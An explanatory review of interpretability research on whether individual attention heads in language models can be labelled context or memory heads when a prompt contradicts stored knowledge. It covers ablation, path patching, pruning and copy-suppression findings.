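# Whether individual attention heads can be labelled as context or memory components

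## What would it mean to label an attention head as context or memory?

When a language model answers a factual question, it can draw on the prompt and on what it learned in training and stores in its weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge, or memory for short. The two usually agree. When the prompt states one answer and the model's memory gives another, the result is a knowledge conflict. A model that looks up documents before answering should usually follow a recent document over an outdated memory, but a model that receives a false or malicious passage should rely on its memory instead.

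Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Some report that certain attention heads, small units that carry information from one word to another, draw on the prompt, while others draw on what the model learned in training. They call these context heads and memory heads. Whether the names fit depends on what a head computes and on how researchers measure its influence.

### The test prompt

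The usual experiment puts a false sentence before an easy question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" Rome is the context answer, and Paris is the memory answer, which the model gives when the false sentence is absent. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and adapts the design from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), where the false sentence names London as the capital of Poland. Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, producing 62,992 prompts from one template.

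Jin and colleagues kept only the questions that the model already answered correctly without the planted sentence. A model that never learned that Paris is the capital of France has no memory answer to conflict with the prompt. On the remaining questions, GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the memory answer 59.2% of the time and the context answer the rest. GPT-J, a later open model, gave the memory answer only 37.5% of the time. Because each model can produce either answer, these prompts are useful for looking for parts of the network that favour one or the other.

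The head labels concern only conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists other kinds of conflict: contradictions between two passages in the same prompt, and contradictions within a model's memory that appear when someone rephrases the question.

### What a head computes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the start of a running total that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each head and block computes a vector and adds it to the token's running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A later component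 can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Even small models have many heads. Pythia-1.4b, one of the models that Yu and colleagues studied, has 384 (24 layers of 16), and GPT-2 XL has 1,200.

A head has four weight matrices, and they do two separate jobs. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, choose which tokens the head reads. For the token at position $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to that point and turns the results into attention weights that add up to one:

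$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors that the head receives, $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, and softmax is the function that exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by the total. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, then decide what the head writes:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

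The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it does with the information, because different matrices determine each.

On the test prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the last position. A head there is copying if it puts most of its attention on "Rome" and its value and output matrices turn the vector for "Rome" into one that raises the score of "Rome". Copying is common. In a one-layer toy model without feed-forward blocks, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of it. Another head might attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes such a head, head 8 in layer 9. When the researchers applied the head's value and output weights to a country's vector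 and translated the result back into words, the correct capital was among the five top-scoring tokens.

Both of these heads read from the prompt, which contains "France" as well as "Rome". The second is a candidate memory head because its weights associate France with Paris, and the prompt does not supply that association. The label therefore describes a combination of what a head attends to and what its matrices do with it, and the equations allow one head to have more than one such combination. A head can divide its attention between "France" and "Rome". The same value and output matrices apply to every token it reads, so they could in principle copy city names and also map countries to their capitals.

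One head can also make several words more likely at once from a single source token. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". What the head writes depends only on the token it reads, here "keep", so it also raises the useless continuations "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### From a vector to a push on an answer

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum of component outputs, each logit is a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the resulting measurement. If $h$ is a head's output at the last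 position and $u_w$ is the column for token $w$, then

$$\text{push on } w = h \cdot u_w$$

For the test prompt, this gives two numbers for each head, $h \cdot u_{\text{Rome}}$ and $h \cdot u_{\text{Paris}}$. A positive number means the head raises that answer's logit, and a negative number means the head lowers it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this the component's direct effect, which is the part of its influence that reaches the logit without passing through anything later in the network.

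Models rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the sum holds only if one treats that scale as fixed. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a push on one token is meaningful only relative to other tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore shift the logits so that their average is zero. A push of 0.8 on Paris then means 0.8 more than the average token gets.

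Many studies reduce the two pushes to one number by subtracting one from the other. For example, Yu and colleagues projected each head's output onto the two city names and took the difference, which shows which name the head makes more likely relative to the other.

### Taking a head away

The direct effect leaves out whatever later components do with a head's output. To include that as well, researchers ablate the head, which means replacing its output with something else and seeing how the answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on some other prompt.

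The choice of what replaces a head's output makes a big difference to the result. Later components learned to work with a residual stream that contains the head's usual contribution. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that replacing that contribution with zeros can put those components in conditions that never occurred in training, even when the missing head had nothing to do with the task. Replacing it with an average is less disruptive. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish "deletion", the loss of information that the head carried, from "spoofing", the harm from a replacement that feeds the rest of the model misleading information.

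To estimate how much of the measured loss comes from the replacement itself, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which it has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss caused by zeros, 33.0% of the loss caused by the mean and 17.7% of the loss caused by resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance was therefore an artefact of the replacement, at least in this one small model and task. If zeroing a head makes the probability of "Paris" collapse, the head may still not have held the knowledge of Paris.

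Resampling has an advantage for conflict prompts because the experimenter chooses what differs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise picking a second prompt that matches the first in everything except the feature of interest. For the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", the head's replacement output could come from the same text with Madrid in place of Rome, which changes only the context answer. It could also come from the original text with Poland in place of France, which keeps Rome as the context answer but changes the memory answer from Paris to Warsaw. A head could matter a great deal in one of these experiments and hardly at all in the other.

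### Four requirements for a clean label

The literature is not of one mind about how much a label claims. Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads may serve "in a mutually exclusive capacity" during a conflict. Yu and colleagues were more guarded, and noted that promoting the memorised capital need not be a head's only job. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, treat exclusivity as an assumption of earlier work and dispute it. The yardstick used here comes from none of these papers. It spells out what a reader would naturally take "context head" or "memory head" to mean:

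1. The head pushes one answer and not the other.
2. It does so on every kind of prompt.
3. Similar specialised heads exist in other models.
4. Removing the head costs the model what the head contributed.

A head that raises Rome and Paris by similar amounts is influential, but it is neither a context head nor a memory head. A head can still be labelled if it raises the competing answer slightly. For example, a head that adds fifteen times as much to Rome as to Paris is a context head on that prompt by any sensible standard.

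A head must behave the same way on every kind of prompt to earn a label, because models respond differently to different kinds of prompt. In a substitution conflict, a single false sentence contradicts what the model knows. In a coherent conflict, a fluent passage argues for the false claim. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) says that a crude substitution signals that something is implausible, whereas models in one earlier experiment went along with fluent false passages 96% of the time. It also cites a study of six models in which an *irrelevant* passage displaced a correct remembered answer in over 60% of cases. A label based only on the Rome sentence might therefore describe a reaction to odd one-line claims. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that results from swapping activations hold only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

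Head 7 of layer 15 in one model has no special relation to head 7 of layer 15 in another, so only a type of head could carry over between models, and researchers would have to find the heads of that type in each one. Whether a type carries over matters for the broader claim that language models in general divide the work between context heads and memory heads, though it may not matter to an engineer who works with a single model.

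The last requirement is that the model depends on what the head writes. If a head adds 1.5 to the score for Rome, removing the head should lower that score by about 1.5. The drop may be smaller because later components sometimes make up part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. A head can therefore contribute to the context answer even if changing the head gives little control over that answer.

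These criteria are demanding, and a head that meets half of them may still deserve its label. But someone who deletes "the memory heads" to make a model follow its prompt is assuming that those heads meet more than half.

### Two invented heads

Suppose an experimenter measures the direct effects of two heads on the test prompt. The heads and all the numbers are invented.

| Head | Push on Rome | Push on Paris | Rome minus Paris |
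|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| B | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

Head A is a clean context head, at least on this prompt. Head B has a difference of −0.1, so anyone who ranks heads by the last column will label it a weak memory head and probably ignore it. But B adds a total of 1.5 logits to the two answers, almost as much as A's 1.6. A head that added nothing to Rome and 0.1 to Paris would have the same difference as B, despite its much smaller effect on the answers.

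The gap appears when each head is removed. Suppose Rome, Paris and all other tokens combined each start with a third of the probability, and later components do not react to the removal. Without head A, Rome falls from 33% to about 10% and Paris rises to about 43%, as expected from removing a context head. Without head B, both answers fall, Rome to about 26% and Paris to about 23%, while the other tokens rise to 51%. B hardly affects the choice between Rome and Paris, but it raises the probability of both relative to other tokens, and neither label describes that effect.

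Measuring only one of the two answers would miss some of a head's effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) notes that a component can support the correct answer by lowering its rivals. An experimenter who measured only Paris would therefore miss a head that subtracted 1.0 from Rome. The simplest remedy is to keep both numbers. Li and colleagues do something close to this when they report how the probabilities of the context answer and the memory answer each change after an intervention on a head.

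## How were context heads and memory heads identified?

Most of the evidence for the labels comes from three studies. In each, the researchers scored every head in a model, labelled the heads with the most extreme scores, and then altered those heads to see whether the model's answers changed as expected from the labels. The first two studies, from 2023 and 2024, are dated because they tested small, old models, from OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion parameters) to LLaMA2-13B (13 billion). The third, from 2025, covers models released in 2024.

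*Memory vs. Context?* reran the behavioural part of the 2023 work on 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Most of the trends held; for example, larger models still rely more on memory. It did not re-test individual heads, but it found that the model's preference between the two answers becomes readable only in the second half of the network, where the heads from the 2023 study are also located.

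### Steering with a single head

Yu and colleagues searched for context and memory heads in Pythia-1.4b, Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL. For each model, they drew 100 conflict prompts on which it gave the context answer and 100 on which it gave the memory answer, spread evenly from rare names to common ones. They then computed the difference between each head's effect on the context city and its effect on the memory city. The heads' roles varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently promoted the same kind of answer, and the researchers shortlisted these.

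To choose from the shortlist, the researchers multiplied each head's value vectors by a number $\alpha$, which scales the head's output by the same factor. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the output, and a negative value reverses its direction. The researchers gave the label to the candidate that flipped the most answers in the intended direction. "Memory head" in this study therefore means the head that steers answers most effectively among those with a consistent direct effect.

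The memory head selected in Pythia-1.4b was head 7 of layer 15, written 15.7. In Pythia-2.8b it was 17.17, and in GPT-2 XL it was 35.19. The context heads are harder to identify because the paper is inconsistent about them. Pythia-1.4b's appears as 19.14, 19.12 and 19.4 in different places, and GPT-2 XL's is in layer 25 in one list and layer 29 in some captions.

Setting $\alpha = -0.7$ on head 15.7 raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memory answers from 43% to 4% on the full set of 62,992 prompts. Yu and colleagues had found that the unmodified model gave the memory answer more often for countries that are common in the training data. After the intervention, a country's frequency had little effect on how often the model did so.

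This is an impressive amount of control for one head out of 384, but it is weaker evidence about what the head normally does, partly because a negative $\alpha$ reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it. If a head normally adds 2 logits to Warsaw's lead over London, then at $\alpha = -0.7$ it subtracts 1.4. The lead changes by 3.4 logits, more than the 2 that the head contributes in the intact model.

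Second, the intervention changed the form of the answers as well as the city they named. The number of outputs beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the latter went on to name the planted city. Before the intervention, 31% of answers named neither city, mostly because the model just repeated the country's name. This share fell to about 10%, so about a third of the net gain in context answers came from answers that had not used memory. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy it.

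The other interventions had much smaller effects. Amplifying the memory head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Amplifying the context head raised context answers by 12 points but lowered memory answers by about 20, so some of the lost memory answers were replaced by answers that matched neither the context nor memory. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention alone may not be enough to raise memory use further, since earlier research links stored facts to the feed-forward blocks.

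Other evidence for the label does not depend on steering. Yu and colleagues took the combined value and output matrix of head 15.7, split it into the directions in which the head writes most strongly, and translated each direction into vocabulary tokens. Many of the results were places and nationalities, such as "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples" for one direction and "Japan", "Singapore" and "Tokyo" for another. The same procedure on the context head gave no recognisable themes. I would expect this contrast if one head supplied geographical knowledge and the other copied whatever it attended to.

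When Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and the same values of $\alpha$ to COUNTERFACT, a dataset of facts from many domains (one prompt includes the claim that Google developed the Apple A5 chip), context answers and memory answers both became rarer and invalid answers more common. They concluded that head 15.7 promotes facts from one field rather than true answers in general. A different sample of prompts led them to head 11.11 instead, which shifted the answers about as effectively, but its weights did not translate into anything readable.

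### Where each answer enters

Jin and colleagues narrowed down where in GPT-2 XL the conflict takes place before examining individual heads. They first zeroed the outputs of whole blocks, five layers at a time. Feed-forward blocks mattered mostly in the early layers, while attention blocks mattered in the middle and late layers, at the last token. Translating the blocks' outputs into words gave a consistent result. From about layer 24 of 48 onwards, the top word from an attention block matched the model's final answer far more often than the top word from a feed-forward block.

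Next, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to particular words in the prompt, which falsely gave Rome as the capital of France. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. So the model copies the context answer from the word that states it and recalls the memory answer from the country's name.

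The division between context heads and memory heads depends on what the prompt contains. Jin and colleagues also tried prompts with two sentences, one saying that the capital of France is Paris and the other that it is Rome. GPT-2 XL gave the memory answer, "Paris", 97.6% of the time, but it copied the word from the prompt. In the first experiment, it had to recall "Paris" by extracting it from "France".

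To find the heads responsible, the researchers began with a score based on gradients. For a head with output $H$, the importance for a given answer is

$$I(h) = \mathbb{E}\left|H^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on that answer, a number that falls as the answer becomes more probable. The gradient gives the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the head's output, and multiplying it by the output itself gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the output shrank to nothing. A head's memory score is its importance for the memory answer minus its importance for the context answer, over prompts where the model chose memory. Its context score is the reverse, over prompts where the model chose context.

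Jin and colleagues labelled the top 5% of heads on each score as memory heads or context heads, which gave 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads in each group. As a check, they translated each head's output into words and compared both groups with another 5% of heads picked at random. The memory heads produced the memory answer much more often than the context answer, and the context heads did the opposite.

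This is the evidence behind their suggestion that the two kinds may be "mutually exclusive" during a conflict, but it supports only the weaker claim that the two groups differ. The two scores come from different sets of prompts, so a head could rank high on both, and an average over 60 heads would not reveal a few that serve both functions.

### Path patching

Jin and colleagues had a worry about their own gradient score: it mixes the influence of the target head with that of other heads. They therefore replaced it with path patching, which earlier interpretability researchers had developed. To score one head as a context head, they ran the model three times:

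1. They ran the original prompt about France and Rome, and recorded the output of every head.
2. They ran a corrupted prompt, with a meaningless placeholder token instead of "Rome", and again recorded every head's output.
3. They ran the original prompt once more, holding every head at its output from the first run except the target head, which got its output from the second.

Only the target head behaves as if the prompt had never mentioned Rome. Because all the other heads stay fixed, later heads cannot react to the change and blur the measurement. The score is the amount by which the context answer's lead over the memory answer shrinks:

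$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P_x(a_c) - P_x(a_m)\big) - \big(P_{\tilde{x}}(a_c) - P_{\tilde{x}}(a_m)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the context answer and the memory answer, $P_x$ is the model's score for an answer in the first run, and $P_{\tilde{x}}$ is its score in the third. If Rome leads Paris by 2.0 in the first run and by 1.4 in the third, the head's context score is 0.6. If the lead instead grows to 2.3 in the third run, the score is −0.3, which means the head was reducing the context answer's lead.

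For memory heads, the placeholder instead replaces "France" in both sentences and "Rome" stays, so the target head can still copy "Rome" but lacks the cue for recalling Paris. The head's score is the drop in Paris's lead over Rome.

Jin and colleagues built a pruning method, PH3, on these scores. To make a model follow its prompt, they deleted the heads with the most *negative* context scores, rather than those with the highest memory scores. These may be different heads. A head that reads only "France" and writes "Paris" would write much the same thing whether or not the prompt mentions Rome, so its context score would be close to zero. A head with a strongly negative score responds to "Rome" in the prompt by making Rome less likely relative to Paris. Successful pruning is therefore evidence that some heads suppress the context answer, but only indirect evidence about heads that retrieve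 facts.

### What pruning achieved

Jin and colleagues zeroed the selected heads in eight models, two each from the OPT, Pythia and LLaMA2 families, plus GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used 200 examples to choose what share of heads to remove, between 1% and 15%, and 5% usually worked well. On world capitals, pruning to favour memory raised the average rate of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning to favour context raised the average rate of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Choosing heads by the older gradient score changed the answers less.

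Jin and colleagues also tested the alternative of telling the model which source to use. The averages for this instruction, alone and combined with pruning, can be calculated from the figures they report for each model.

| Intervention | Memory answers, when memory is the aim | Context answers, when context is the aim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20.8% | 85.3% |
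| Pruning | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| Pruning and instruction | not reported | 98.4% |

An instruction alone was nearly as effective as pruning at producing answers from the context, but it backfired when the goal was answers from memory. Asking LLaMA2-13B to ignore the context cut its memory answers from 60.6% to 0.4%. Pruning is therefore distinctive for increasing memory answers, which Yu and colleagues had raised by only a few points with a single head.

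Jin and colleagues claimed that the heads they identified on one dataset work on others, which goes further than anything in the 2023 study. They computed the scores on world capitals only, then pruned the same heads for questions about official languages, the countries of cities and the continents of countries. They also had a chatbot rewrite the one-line false statements as longer passages. In GPT-2 XL, pruning to favour memory raised the share of memory-based answers from 42.2% to 74.4% on languages, from 37.2% to 50.9% on countries and from 47.2% to 93.3% on capitals with the rewritten passages. In LLaMA2-13B, the share on languages rose from 1.6% to 71.2%. The researchers concluded that they had found "universal memory and context heads".

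"Universal" is too strong for this evidence. These relations are all geographical, so the results are compatible with what Yu and colleagues found in head 15.7, which specialised in places and not other facts. Some of the transfers also went wrong. When the researchers pruned OPT-1.3B to favour context, its context answers on continents fell from 80.8% to 44.1% and its memory answers from 19.2% to 1.6%, so over half of its answers named neither. When they pruned OPT-2.7B to favour memory, its reported rate of memory answers on the rewritten passages fell from 46.6% to 2.8%, so either the pruning had the opposite of its intended effect or two columns were switched.

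A test outside geography gave smaller gains. Jin and colleagues supplied five retrieved passages with each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the output. They report that pruning combined with an instruction to use the context improved results by an average of 6.2 points across three models. Pruning alone gave about 4.8 points, and the instruction alone about 2.4. Because every prompt contained at least one relevant passage, these gains mainly reflect better use of context and provide little evidence about memory heads.

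Jin and colleagues wrote that the heads may have other functions, such as tracking dependencies across a text, and that they had not examined how pruning affects the model's other abilities. Other researchers have since tested the same pruning, and their findings affect how far the original results can be trusted.

### Open book against closed book

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for the labels. It studies the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and calls context heads "in-context heads" and memory heads "parametric heads". It uses the NQ-Swap dataset rather than one-line claims about capitals. NQ-Swap pairs each of 4,746 Natural Questions items with a passage in which a false answer replaces the true one. In one example, the passage credits the country singer Carrie Underwood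 with expanding the palace of Versailles.

Their scoring method starts from the logit of the answer and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides the logit among the components that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until every head has a share, called its relevance. One backward pass covers all the heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues kept only positive relevance, so the score records how much a head supports an answer and leaves out any suppression. They then compared two situations:

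$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(\text{context answer})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(\text{memory answer})\big]$$

In the open-book setting, the model sees the altered passage and gives the false answer. In the closed-book setting, it sees only the question and answers correctly. $R_h$ is the total relevance of head $h$. The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads, so each group makes up 10% to 15% of a model's heads.

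This design has an advantage over the earlier ones because the model cannot copy the answer when there is no passage, so the closed-book score must reflect knowledge from training. However, the two halves of the score come from different prompts, and a head's parametric label describes its behaviour when there is no conflict.

In Llama 3.1, zeroing 20 heads of the relevant group cut recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output, by 14% to 64% depending on the setting. Zeroing 100 cut it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads barely changed recall. The losses were similar on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, although the researchers had scored the heads only on NQ-Swap. This is better evidence of transfer than the geographical relations provide, because both datasets cover a wide range of topics.

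The three models also had a similar layout, with in-context heads concentrated in the middle layers and parametric heads in the early and late ones. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined *LLaVA-NeXT*, which takes both images and text, and identified 20 heads that favour the model's stored knowledge and 20 that favour an image contradicting it. Both groups were concentrated in the final layers.

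### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Kahardipraja and colleagues then tested what information the heads carry, which ablation cannot show. They first divided the context heads into task heads, which draw their relevance mainly from the words of the question, and retrieval heads, which draw theirs from the answer's words in the passage. The tests used short biographies of 4,255 real people.

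The researchers recorded each task head's output on a biography followed by a question such as "At which date was he born?" They amplified these outputs and inserted them while the model read another person's biography with no question. Llama 3.1 answered the missing question with 95% recall, compared with 18% for random heads. The other two models reached 88% or more.

To test the parametric heads, the researchers gave Mistral the unfinished sentence "John Steinbeck worked as" and recorded the outputs of 50 of these heads. When they inserted those outputs into a question about where Paul McCartney was born, the model answered "Salinas, California", Steinbeck's birthplace. The original sentence did not mention Salinas, so the heads must have carried information about Steinbeck that the model had learned in training. Across the three models, recall of the first person's details was 35% to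 44%, compared with 7% to 13% with random heads.

To test the retrieval heads, researchers hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The models reproduced the title with 87% to 97% recall, compared with at most 16% when random heads were forced to attend to it instead. A linear classifier given only how strongly the retrieval heads write the answer also distinguished context answers from memory answers in all three models, scoring at least 94%, where guessing would score 50%.

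These tests are the best available evidence that the labels correspond to something real. They show that each group of heads can do the job it is named for, but not that it does only that job, because the reported experiments test each group only on its own job. Nobody inserted the output of retrieval heads to see whether it also carried facts about Steinbeck, for example. The task heads are also specific to their task. Those from question answering failed to make a model translate, and the researchers had to find a separate set of 15 heads for translation.

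### What the 2025 results show about overlap

The method prevents the two groups of 100 heads from overlapping, because it takes them from opposite ends of a single ranking. A head that matters equally in both situations, like the invented head B described earlier, ranks in the middle with the heads that do nothing. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some of these intermediate heads "are not exclusively specialized" for either role, and they leave them for future research.

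Other results make the groups harder to separate. Some of Gemma 2's task heads fall on the parametric side of the ranking. When the researchers inserted only the task heads that were also strong in-context heads, Gemma 2's recall for dates of birth dropped from 99% to 22%, so much of that recall depended on heads outside the in-context group. Removing in-context heads also lowered recall in the closed-book setting, where there is no passage to read. This is probably because some of them process the question, which is part of the prompt in both settings. The in-context category therefore includes more than heads that copy the answer from the context, but this does not mean that in-context heads store facts.

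The conflict tests most closely match how people would use the labels. With the altered passage in place, the researchers removed in-context heads and measured recall of the memory answer, then removed parametric heads and measured recall of the context answer.

| Heads removed and answer measured | Model | None | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context heads, memory answer | Llama 3.1 | 9.5% | 24.1% | 35.1% | 16.9% |
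| | Mistral | 12.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| | Gemma 2 | 13.3% | 27.7% | 20.3% | 9.2% |
| Parametric heads, context answer | Llama 3.1 | 68.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| | Mistral | 67.6% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 62.0% |
| | Gemma 2 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

With 20 heads removed, all six results change in the direction expected from the labels. As more in-context heads are removed, only Mistral's memory answers keep recovering, and at 100 heads they nearly reach the 46.3% it scores with no passage. Llama 3.1 peaks at 35.1%, well below its closed-book 51.6%, and then falls by half. Gemma 2 peaks at 27.7% and ends up giving fewer memory answers than it did with no heads removed. If the in-context heads did nothing except bring in the passage's answer, removing more of them should not have reversed the recovery in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

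## Does a head's score show what the head does?

Most of the scores described so far compare two answers. A head counts as a memory head if it raises Paris relative to Rome, which it can do by adding to Paris or subtracting from Rome. If the prompt never mentions Paris, adding to it takes some knowledge of France, but a head can subtract from Rome without any such knowledge because the word is in the prompt. "Memory head" can therefore mean a head that favours the memory answer or one that retrieves it, and good evidence that a head does the first can be weak evidence that it does the second.

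### Memory heads that read the false answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and the larger Pythia-6.9B. For each model, they took 10,000 facts from COUNTERFACT that the model could complete correctly and put a false version before each one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of these prompts. The researchers then scored each head by its contribution to the false answer minus its contribution to the true one.

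Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7 and L11H10 in the papers) stood out for favouring the true answer. They accounted for 33% and 37%, respectively, of all the push in the network towards the true answer. Ablating both cut true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. On this evidence, they are the model's memory heads.

The two heads don't seem to recall who developed the iPhone, because a head that did should attend to "iPhone", and both attend mainly to "Google". They lower the logit of the false answer, "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head in the network. Their effect on the true answer's logit is below the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the true answer gains mostly because these heads lower the false answer's logit. Other components must already give "Apple" a high logit, or lowering "Google" would not be enough to put "Apple" first.

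They confirmed this by multiplying by 5 each head's attention weight from the last token to the false answer. True answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 small, where this changed only two of 33,264 attention values. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised true answers from 30% to about 50%. When these heads attend more to "Google", the model becomes less likely to answer "Google", whereas a copying head would make that answer more likely.

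### Copy suppression

One of the two heads already had a detailed description. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where there is usually no false claim to resist. They describe its main operation in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will be one that has already appeared, here "love".
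2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The first evidence came from the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated what the value and output matrices write when the head attends only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. They then examined the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends. For 95.72% of tokens, a prediction of the token matched that token's key better than any other token's key. The head therefore attends to tokens the model is about to predict and lowers their scores, and neither calculation involves facts about the world.

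Weights show what a head can do, so McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of its behaviour on real text fits the description. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. This meant keeping its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own score. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average:

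$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{everything replaced}}}$$

$D$ is the average distance between the intact model's predictions and the altered model's. If copy suppression were all the head did, the numerator would be zero and the result 100%. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. The rest is unexplained, and the researchers cannot predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

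An experiment with random text is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small recalls facts. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, many models learn to continue the repetition. Head 10.7 opposed this continuation more than any other head in the model, although a random sequence has no true answer to recall.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

Alternatively, the heads may suppress "Google" because it contradicts the model's stored knowledge of who developed the iPhone. The memory label would then be more accurate, because the heads would depend on stored knowledge to selectively suppress false answers, even though they never write "Apple". The usual conflict prompt cannot distinguish this from general copy suppression, because the answer in the prompt is always false.

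Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, separated the two explanations by making the first sentence true: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Amplifying the heads should have little effect here if they suppress only falsehoods, but should make the model worse at repeating the correct statement if they suppress copying in general. The researchers used the same two models and amplified the same heads, again by multiplying their attention to the answer in the first sentence.

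The share of true answers fell steadily as the multiplier grew. In GPT-2 small it fell below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B it was also below 70% at 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues concluded that general copy suppression fits these results better.

The second test shows that these heads help little with recall. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 small prompts, the subject already contains the true answer. For example, a model asked who developed the Apple A5 chip can copy "Apple" from the prompt without remembering anything. With the heads amplified tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts with such a hint and on 23% of those without one. On the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one 45% of the time. Suppressing the false answer helped mainly when the true one was available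 elsewhere in the text. The gap between prompts with and without a hint was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where amplification raised true answers on prompts without a hint from about 30% to about 40%, so the larger model was recalling more of the answers.

The reproduction also set the multiplier to 0, which stops the two GPT-2 small heads from reading the false answer without changing the rest of their attention. True answers fell from 412 to 65 out of 10,000, or 0.65%, the same rate that Ortu and colleagues reported after ablating the heads. So nearly all of what the two heads contribute to the true answer on these prompts must depend on reading the false answer.

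The case against selective suppression is strong for GPT-2 small, because the amplification results agree with the weights and with the head's behaviour on web text. Amplifying random heads in the same layers by a factor of up to 10 mostly left the model giving the false answer, so the effect is specific to these heads. The case is weaker for Pythia-6.9B. A tenfold increase takes a head well outside its normal range, so a model that starts answering "the" may simply be malfunctioning. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models.

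### Not every memory head is a suppressor

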